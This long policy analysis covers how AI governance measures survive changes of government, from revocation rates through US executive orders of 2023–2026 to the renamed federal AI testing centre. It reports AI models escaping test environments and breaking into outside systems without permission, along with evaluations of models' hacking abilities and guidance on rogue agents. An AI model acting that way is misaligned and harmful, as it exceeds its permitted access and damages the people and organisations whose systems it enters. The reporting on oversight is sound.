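Lowande and Poznansky studied why some presidential orders survive successors who oppose them. They distinguish a policy, which sets what the government will do in future, from its outcomes, which may be impossible to undo. For example, a president who stops leasing public land for drilling can't restore oil already extracted, and one who tightens secrecy rules can't make published documents secret again. Orders with immediate effects on government property or staff were about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked. A change of party led to revocations mainly among orders whose effects were continuing and could still be changed.

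This differs from policy feedback because it doesn't require supporters. An oil company with a lease will lobby to keep it, but the oil already extracted would be gone even if nobody lobbied. For AI, this suggests that an order can have a lasting effect if it quickly leads to published test methods or data, whereas an instruction to report every year lasts only as long as presidents want the reports. It also means that some orders survive only because their effects would last anyway and revoking them would achieve nothing, so their survival is unimportant.

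An order that has survived so far may still be revoked. Lowande and Poznansky cited President Clinton's order on environmental justice as an example of durability, since it had remained in force even though Presidents Bush and Trump opposed the work of the office it supported. Trump revoked it in January 2025, after their article appeared.

There is also little evidence on whether the way officials draft an order affects how long it lasts. In a post on the regulation blog Notice & Comment, Thrower said her study focused on constraints from outside the executive branch, and she called for research on those inside it. It seems plausible that an order lasts longer if the agencies that must carry it out helped write it, but nobody appears to have tested this properly.

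### Statutes and spending programmes

Congress has to pass a new law to undo an old one, so repeal is rarer and slower. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Converting this count to a hazard rate would require the number of major laws in force each year.

The repeals came in bursts. *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (LegBranch, 2015), Ragusa and Birkhead's summary of their work, links the bursts to ideologically united majorities that had just come to power after a long time in the minority. Repeal also became more likely as the coalition behind a law lost its seats, and less likely when the House and the Senate were further apart. This fits veto player theory well. It also suggests that how long an AI law's opponents have been out of power may matter as much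 as whether they win the next election.

In an earlier study of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006, Ragusa estimated how the risk of repeal changes as a law ages. According to the political science blog Good Authority, he counted a law as repealed if Congress removed at least one major provision. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he reported that the risk rises for about ten years after enactment and then falls steadily. He therefore expected the health reform that Congress had just passed to be most at risk more than a decade later.

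That law's history roughly fits the pattern. Its opponents held more than fifty votes on repeal between 2013 and 2016 without success. In 2017 Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, and two years later it repealed three of the taxes that helped pay for the reform. The law survived, but it lost important parts in its eighth and tenth years. If AI statutes follow the same pattern, the laws of 2024 and 2025 will be at greatest risk in the mid-2030s, and their survival so far is little evidence that they will last.

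Congress can change a law without repealing it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined why Congress soon alters some significant laws and leaves others alone. They argue that this depends partly on conditions when the law passed, particularly whether government was divided and how much the House and Senate disagreed. They also expected complex laws to change more often, because legislators are less certain of their effects. They count a law as changed whether Congress strengthened or weakened it, so they measure stability rather than the loss of a gain.

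Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, linked the survival of federal programmes to the party coalitions both at enactment and afterwards. Maltzman and Shipan also looked at politics in both periods. Programmes seem to be safer than agencies. At the termination rate of about 1% a year that Patashnik and Zelizer cite for young spending programmes, about 90% would remain after ten years. An AI law that funds research or training might have some of this safety, but a reporting duty has no funding recipients to defend it.

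### International organisations

Of the 218 international organisations that had ended by 2015, member states formally dissolved 58 and let 48 lapse through inactivity. Another 61 had successors that took over at least some of their work, and 40 merged with other organisations or became part of them. So some cooperation continued in nearly half of the cases.

After allowing for other differences, European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, and African and American ones about six times. Wars and, in Africa, decolonisation explain much of this. Organisations with many members were less likely to end, as were those that did technical or scientific work. Security organisations seem to have been the most likely to end, though this result is statistically significant only if an organisation with a successor counts as a survivor.

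Thirty-one of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914 were still working in 1929. Several still exist today, including the International Telecommunication Union, the Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. They set standards that almost every country needed and that had little effect on the balance of power. An international network of AI testing institutes may or may not belong in this group, because its methods are technical but governments increasingly treat what it tests as a matter of national security.

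Technical work didn't always save an organisation. In 1902 governments founded a secretariat to standardise the names of drugs. It had only nine members when the First World War broke out, and its work soon stopped. Governments made new efforts between the wars, but the functions planned for the secretariat passed to the World Health Organization only after 1948. A gap of more than thirty years would be far too long for a safety measure that people needed in the meantime, though historians might call the eventual outcome a success.

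*The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815 and finds that minor ones die at a considerably higher rate. Most international AI bodies are small so far.

Young organisations were also more fragile. About 22% of the deaths came within ten years of founding and 51% within twenty, and the risk eased after about thirty years. This could be because of increasing returns, with each organisation becoming safer as it gains members and expertise, or simply because the fragile organisations die first. Suppose that half of all new organisations have a 10% risk of dying each year and the other half 1%, and that neither rate ever changes. The average risk starts at 5.5%, but after twenty years most of the fragile organisations have gone, and the average among the survivors is only about 2.2%. Likewise, AI institutes that have lasted ten years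 may be safer only because they were strong from the start.

These figures treat an organisation as alive until it has been inactive for ten years or has formally ended. Gray used a stricter test in her study of zombie organisations, which covered 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She estimated how much their members should trade with each other given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. She classed an organisation as a zombie in any year when it was active but its members traded less than expected. Her percentages for living, zombie and dead organisations are therefore shares of years rather than of organisations, and an organisation can recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years.

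Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if they could attract good staff and if those staff could make decisions without constant approval from member states. As a proxy for staff quality, she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in a difficult city, which was zero for Brussels and 50% for Freetown in Sierra Leone. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM is based in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when the organisation began. As the city became poorer and more violent, CARICOM found it harder to fill senior posts, and young professionals stayed only long enough to improve their CVs.

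Both of Gray's measures are crude. Countries may trade little for reasons that no secretariat can affect, and difficult cities tend to be in poor countries, although she allowed for members' total income. But the result is probably relevant to AI institutes, which have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies they test, and so may need competitive salaries as much as they need a statute.

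### Corporate pledges

The closest match to an AI company's safety pledge is probably a corporate climate target, since a company sets it voluntarily and can drop it without breaking the law. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, using the companies' reports to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions either from its own operations or from the energy it bought. On average, the companies promised to cut emissions by about 24%.

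Of these companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their target and 88 (about 8%) reported missing it. The other 320 (31%) continued to report to CDP but stopped mentioning the target before giving a final result. Jiang and colleagues say these targets "disappeared". One of the 320 was Finland's national airline, Finnair. Its 2020 financial statements didn't mention its target for that year and instead had new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

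Some companies had replaced a 2020 target with a more ambitious one, so a disappearance wasn't always a retreat. But among the companies that had promised a fixed total cut and then stopped mentioning it, 63% would have missed it. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported missing them. The pandemic can't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

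Hardly anyone noticed when climate targets failed or disappeared. The media covered only three of the 88 reported failures and none of the disappearances. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in the share prices or environmental ratings of companies that missed their targets, and no significant rise in shareholder complaints. Announcing the targets, however, had improved both ratings and media coverage. In the invented example of a promise to pause AI development, the company lost 5 units of trust when it broke the promise. The penalty for breaking a typical climate target seems to have been close to zero.

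Two of the exceptions are FedEx and Kraft Heinz, whose failures made the news. Their shares fell by about 4% and 6% respectively, relative to the returns expected from market movements, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Both had admitted the failure in their own reports. These are only two cases, but if only companies that admit a failure are penalized, others will learn not to report theirs.

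Disclosure laws didn't solve this problem. In countries that required environmental disclosure, 34% of companies' targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may have dropped targets to avoid missing them in public. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have exaggerated their successes. Either way, a law that makes AI companies publish their safety promises should probably also make them report what happened to each one.

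The companies in this sample set targets voluntarily, had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, and assessed their own results. So 61% may overstate how often companies in general keep such promises.

More encouragingly, Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) reports that the number of net zero targets kept growing in 2025 despite a political backlash, and that rollbacks were still the exception. But many of these targets don't fall due for decades, so keeping them on a website today takes little effort. Jiang and colleagues' results are a better test of whether pledges last because the companies' deadlines had arrived.

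### Applying the rates to AI

The studies are easier to compare after converting their results to yearly rates where possible. The ten-year figures assume that each rate stays constant:

| Sample | Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies founded 1946–1997 | 3.8% | 68% |
| International organisations in the 1990s | 2.0% | 82% |
| Young US spending programmes | 1% | 90% |
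| International organisations in the 1980s | 0.5% | 95% |
| US agencies that existed in 1923 | 0.3% | 97% |

All of these rates are below the 5% the model above used for a durable gain. Even at 3.8% a year, four independent gains would have about a 46% chance of all lasting through five dangerous years. These low rates are some reason to doubt that governments usually undo what they inherit. But the averages include many quiet years, and Lewis's results suggest that the risk is several times higher after the kind of political change AI safety advocates fear most.

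The record of AI bodies is too short to show whether they are safer or more fragile than this. If someone followed ten AI institutes for two years each and none closed, that would be only twenty institute-years of observation. Even if each institute had a 14% chance of closing each year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no closures, and at that rate fewer than half of the institutes would last five years. The institutes also aren't independent, since governments copy each other, so the real uncertainty is even larger.

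Formal survival is a poor measure of success because it can make losses look larger or smaller than they were. Lewis counts some agencies as dead although their work continued elsewhere, and the 1986 revocations removed orders that had already stopped doing anything. But an organisation or programme counts as alive in all the table's rates even if it has lost its best people and achieves very little. The rates are probably most useful for comparing legal forms, such as a statute with an executive order, and least useful for predicting how much protection will be left in five years.

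AI changes quickly, which makes this problem worse. The Universal Postal Union can do much the same job for decades because the post changes slowly. But if Congress left a compute threshold unchanged for ten years, a researcher would record the rule as stable even if it no longer covered the most dangerous models.

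## US executive orders on AI: rescinded, partly kept, partly rebuilt

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. President Trump, who had campaigned on repealing it, revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Much of the work agencies did under the order has outlasted it, and in 2026 the Trump administration began to rebuild one of the parts it had removed, in a different form.

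### What the 2023 order required

Most of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) instructed federal agencies. The main requirement for companies, in section 4.2, was to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations of computation. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The company had to describe how it protected the model from theft and hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until NIST wrote fuller guidance, those results had to cover whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

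The order gave nobody the power to stop a release. A company whose model did badly in the tests had to report the result but could still release the model.

In a critique, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that Biden based section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. This made the duty binding without a new statute, but a later president could stop using the power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the regulation when Biden left office. The new administration could therefore abandon the proposal without the public notice and comment period normally needed to remove a finished regulation.

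### What happened to each part

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Order 14148, which also cancelled many of Biden's other actions. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend or change whatever conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, written the next day, described three possible outcomes. The administration might keep the parts that supported American leadership and remove the burdens, repeal everything and start again, or repeal the old policies without replacing them. It ended up treating different parts differently.

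The reporting duty ended with the order. Nothing else required the reports, and Order 14179 put nothing in their place. (The 10^26 figure survived, because state legislators later used it.)

The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, rewrote its rules on how agencies use AI. Its March 2024 memo, M-24-10, required agencies to take minimum precautions with AI systems that could affect people's safety or rights, or stop using them. The Council on Foreign Relations counted the memo among the most important results of President Biden's AI order. Its replacement, M-25-21 of April 2025, grouped both kinds of system under the label "high-impact". It kept testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight, but dropped the specific duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It also moved the deadline for compliance from December 2024 to April 2026.

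The same memo kept the chief AI officers that Biden's order had required agencies to appoint, though the White House now described them as advocates for AI, a somewhat different job. It also kept the public inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI. Revoking Biden's order could not have ended the inventories, because Trump had first ordered them in December 2020 and Congress wrote them into law two years later.

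The rules on synthetic DNA are the hardest to classify. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and screening means checking that nobody is ordering the parts of a dangerous pathogen. Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the government first published guidance in 2010, industry turned it into standards, and Biden's order then made screening a condition of federal funding. According to ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone with federal money for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework.

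In May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace this framework. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new version existed. ASPR promises on its web page to provide an update once the new framework is available. Suppliers can still screen voluntarily, so the practice may have continued, but nobody outside the government can say with confidence what the rule is. In effect, the policy has been postponed without a new date. This seems to have happened without much hostility to the policy itself, since the stated aim of the May 2025 order was to make biological research safer.

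### Why finished work outlived the order

Once an agency has done what an executive order requires, any memo or guidance it issued has its own authority and must be found and cancelled separately. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that agencies had essentially finished the tasks in Biden's AI order before he left office, so the repeal by itself changed little. Short deadlines helped, as most tasks were due within a year.

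Lowande and Poznansky's distinction between a policy and its outcomes fits well here. The reporting duty was the clearest example of a policy that is useful only while it continues. Each report covered one model, and what officials learned about 2024 models was soon out of date.

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, marks the whole order as defunct. That is accurate, but it leaves out the memos and inventories that survived. Counting the surviving products would be just as misleading, because it would suggest that most of the order lasted. The surviving memos, officers and inventories govern how the government itself uses AI, while the part that told officials about the most capable privately held models ended. The main exception is the government's testing centre, which Order 14179 did not mention. For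 someone worried about catastrophic risk, the loss of that information about private models probably outweighs the rest.

Finishing a task early protects it if the original order is cancelled, but not if a later order targets it directly. Officials had finished the DNA framework nine months before Trump took office, but a second order aimed at the framework still left it in doubt.

### The argument over rescission

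The administration argued that Biden's order slowed American companies in a race the country had to win. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on its own 2026 order, the White House calls the earlier policies "overreaching and harmful" and contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with working alongside the companies that lead the world. The administration also complained that some of the policies reflected ideological bias or social agendas, which may explain why the budget office's memo dropped the discrimination duties but kept the testing duties.

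The legal basis was also open to question. If a president can use a defence production law to demand routine reports from civilian software companies, a later president can use it to demand something more intrusive, without Congress voting on either demand.

As an argument about cost, though, the case against section 4.2 is weak. When Biden signed the order, outside estimates put every known model below the 10^26 threshold, and reporting would be a small expense for any company that could afford a training run of that size. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that Biden's order placed only two main kinds of regulation on AI and cloud companies, both much smaller than what the Trump administration has since assembled. The complaint about burdens is more plausible for the order as a whole, which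 directed dozens of agencies to write guidance at the same time.

It is harder to say what the country lost by ending the reports. In April 2026, about fifteen months after the repeal, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. A report to the Commerce Department would probably have added little, because Anthropic itself announced the danger. The reports would have been more useful if a developer had found a similar danger and not disclosed it.

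### The government asks to see models early

The announcement of Mythos started the process that led to a new order. The White House prepared a draft in May 2026 but dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One (2026). The draft asked for 90 days with new models, while the order Trump signed about two weeks later, on 2 June, asked for 30. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted the shorter period and the order's explicit rejection of licensing as a sign that the administration wanted to see advanced models without having to approve them.

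*Executive Order 14409* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, directs officials to develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

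The order's period for government access is up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with its partners, who get it before the public does. Some reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), instead described it as 30 days before public release. Officials could have more than 30 days before the public gets the model, but they could also have less, because the order sets a maximum and no minimum.

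Every step is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed such a scheme anyway without a new law or an existing statutory power. The order invokes no such power, although Biden's order claimed one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the scheme could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problems. The order also provided no new money. According to the briefing, some of the tasks resemble ones in Biden's order, but the emphasis has moved from safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to security, such as protection from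 cyberattacks.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, a far more forceful step than the order's text had suggested. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute at New York University, called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Center for American Progress reports that the controls forced both models out of public access altogether. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July.

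Critics of different political leanings drew the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory approval in practice. The Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI. But the government had taken a rival's best model off the market two weeks before the request to OpenAI, so ignoring the request would have been reckless.

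### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to write the rules of the voluntary scheme. On 3 August an official confirmed that they had finished this framework on time but gave no details of its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

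The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models it covers. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

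There is good reason to keep the test questions secret. A published hacking benchmark would show attackers which skills matter most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But that doesn't obviously justify secrecy about who has to be told what, how long a review takes, or how a company can object.

The secrecy has already hurt competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had seen the framework by September, while officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. The Center for American Progress raised a more serious worry, that a president could use an unpublished process to reward friends. Its example is a White House that secretly gives the Republican campaign early access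 to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. The Center offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the scheme has survived. If the administration stopped reviewing models under the framework, or started using the reviews to influence what chatbots say about politics, only the companies and officials involved would know.

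### The September pact

Over the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into computer systems during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called these incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Some industry leaders were suggesting that development should slow down.

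On 29 September Trump brought leaders of AI companies to the White House and signed a short agreement with six of them: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google), Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (the chip maker Nvidia) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new term for AI.

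webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, gives most of the text. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent the model from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
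2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

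The pact creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing". He also said that he would appoint somebody to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people would monitor it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They note that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what the pact covers. Amodei called the pact "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

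The third and fourth layers could be useful, because an auditor who reports to the board can bypass an executive who ignores warnings. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But the reported text sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and it includes no penalty for hiring a lenient auditor. Companies will often be able to keep such a promise with little effort, so the pact's survival to 2030 would be weak evidence on its own that it changed anything.

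### A recovery or a weaker replacement?

The arrangements of 2023 and 2026 differ on nearly every point that matters to a developer.

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order and its framework | September 2026 pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Any company training a model above the compute threshold | Nobody; developers may take part | Six companies, by their own promise |
| What is tested | Biological, cyber and self-copying dangers, tested by the company | Hacking ability, tested by the government | Capabilities and alignment, tested by the company and an outside auditor |
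| What is public | The order and its thresholds, but not the reports | The order, but not the benchmark or the framework | The promise; audit reports go to the company's board |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody under the order | Nobody under the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | The company |

The newer system has a clearly better trigger, which is a measured ability instead of an amount of computation and so should suffer less from drift. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes this argument, calling the benchmark a "sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's order. It also argues that a compulsory system could later be built on the benchmark, despite the newer order's disclaimer.

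Early access for government testers is only partly new. Biden's order relied on companies' own test results, but during his presidency NIST also made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers, whereas the June order invites developers in general.

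The newer system also covers fewer dangers than Biden's reporting duty, which included biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The benchmark in the June order measures only hacking, and the September pact leaves the other dangers to the companies. A developer whose model was mediocre at hacking but very good at virology could therefore fall outside the federal scheme.

Judged by effect, the US government has been much stronger on AI in 2026 than it was in 2023. It took two models off the market and delayed a third within a month, while no release is known to have stopped because of Biden's order. But it did so through export controls and informal requests, so its strength depends on what officials want at any given time. The result is probably best described as a partial replacement. The government has gained a formal scheme for early review of models that are good at hacking,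 backed by more power than before, but has lost a public rule that applied to every large developer.

If the June order counts as a return, the gap lasted a little over sixteen months, which would correspond to a rebuilding rate of about 0.7 a year in the simple model of loss and rebuilding. If only a legal duty to report counts, neither of the 2026 arrangements has closed the gap. One case can't settle the rate, and this one seems to have depended on a scare. An administration that opposed AI regulation set up a review scheme because a model turned out to be very good at hacking, and it asked for promises after models had hacked people. This is close to Higgs's account of how governments acquire powers in a crisis. It also fits the case of DNA screening, where there was no comparable biological incident and the framework still had not been replaced long after the deadline.

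The next president could cancel the June order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's, but may have less reason to. In 2025 only Democrats had built a federal system for monitoring frontier models, so Republicans lost nothing of their own by removing it. Now both parties have built one, and many of the Democrats' allies complain that Trump's version has too few rules, so Democrats are more likely to write it into law than to abolish it.

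## Government AI safety institutes: renamed, redirected or strengthened

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order but left in place the government office that tests AI models, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The office is still part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department, but is now on its third name. It has gained testing agreements with more companies, but it has also lost two directors in one year, and officials have told it to stop publishing some of its results. Britain's institute, also founded in 2023, dropped "safety" from its name too, but has grown far larger.

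### From AISI to CAISSI

The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its purpose in March 2024 as reducing the risks of AI models. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, she also emphasised watermarking AI-made content so that people can tell it from real content. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on testing their major models. NIST lists a pre-release model test that the institute carried out jointly with the British institute.

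On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the American institute a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in government. It would test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and examine foreign models for hidden backdoors. Although the office was founded to reduce risk, it would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

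People disagreed about how much had changed. In a statement, Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness.

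For the first year Carson was mostly right about the testing. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it now had agreements with five companies instead of two. But Carvao's reading fits what the centre published. Although the staff went on testing American models, every model that NIST names in its list of the centre's work since mid-2025 is Chinese.

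The centre's leadership was much less stable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile to his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the centre's acting head.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. As a result, CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Since every agency had to adopt the new term, this renaming is weak evidence about the centre's purpose.

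| | AISI (from 2023) | CAISI (from June 2025) | CAISSI (from autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Reduce the risks of AI models | Test for security dangers, help industry, oppose burdensome foreign rules | No separate change of aim announced with the order on vocabulary |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly | In 2026, Collin Burns for four days, then Chris Fall for three months | NIST's director, as acting head |
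| Companies with testing agreements | Two | Five from May 2026 | No announced change |
| Examples of published work | A joint test with Britain before release | Evaluations of Chinese models | Guidance on AI agents that escape control |

The centre has stayed small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 8 November 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

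Its staff are better than these figures suggest. In July Transformer described them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI. But the Associated Press reported departures, and a body this small can lose much of its ability if a few specialists leave.

### What the public stopped seeing

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order on early access to frontier models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI could continue its tests internally. The instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or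 develop biological weapons. The month before, the Commerce Department had deleted a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why.

The centre has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and found its overall capabilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released seven months earlier. Six days later the centre and the British institute published a joint report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten practices that NIST and two security agencies issued in October for dealing with AI agents that escape control. The centre is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about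 how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that people get from using a model.

CAISI published at least three evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and May 2026, and at least two more within seven weeks of the reported pause. By a simple count, publication didn't slow down, so the pause either covered only some reports or soon weakened.

The real loss is in what the reports disclose about the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives detailed results for Kimi K3. Testers asked it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. For the best American models, the written findings give only a combined average of 28.5 steps, without naming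 the models. Readers can tell from those findings that some American models are far more dangerous than Kimi K3, but not which companies made them.

The British institute did publish results for named American models. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the institute's hardest hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, and completed the same simulated attack in two of ten attempts. This weakens the security argument for the American pause, since British officials evidently thought that publishing scores without the methods was safe. The public also lost less information than it might have, but Americans now depend on a foreign government for some public information about American companies' models.

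A second loss is the publication of findings on Chinese models, which seems to have stopped under the same administration that asked for it. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan told the centre to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited a report that the centre had stopped publishing such results.

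Republicans objected to the pause too. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that open findings help later researchers and let American businesses learn about security holes in Chinese models. Budd asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Public CAISI reports could also have let outsiders find mistakes, providing a partial check on the NSA's director, who has the power under the June order both to define what counts as a dangerous hacking model and to decide which models meet that standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this arrangement leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors.

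### Closer to the White House

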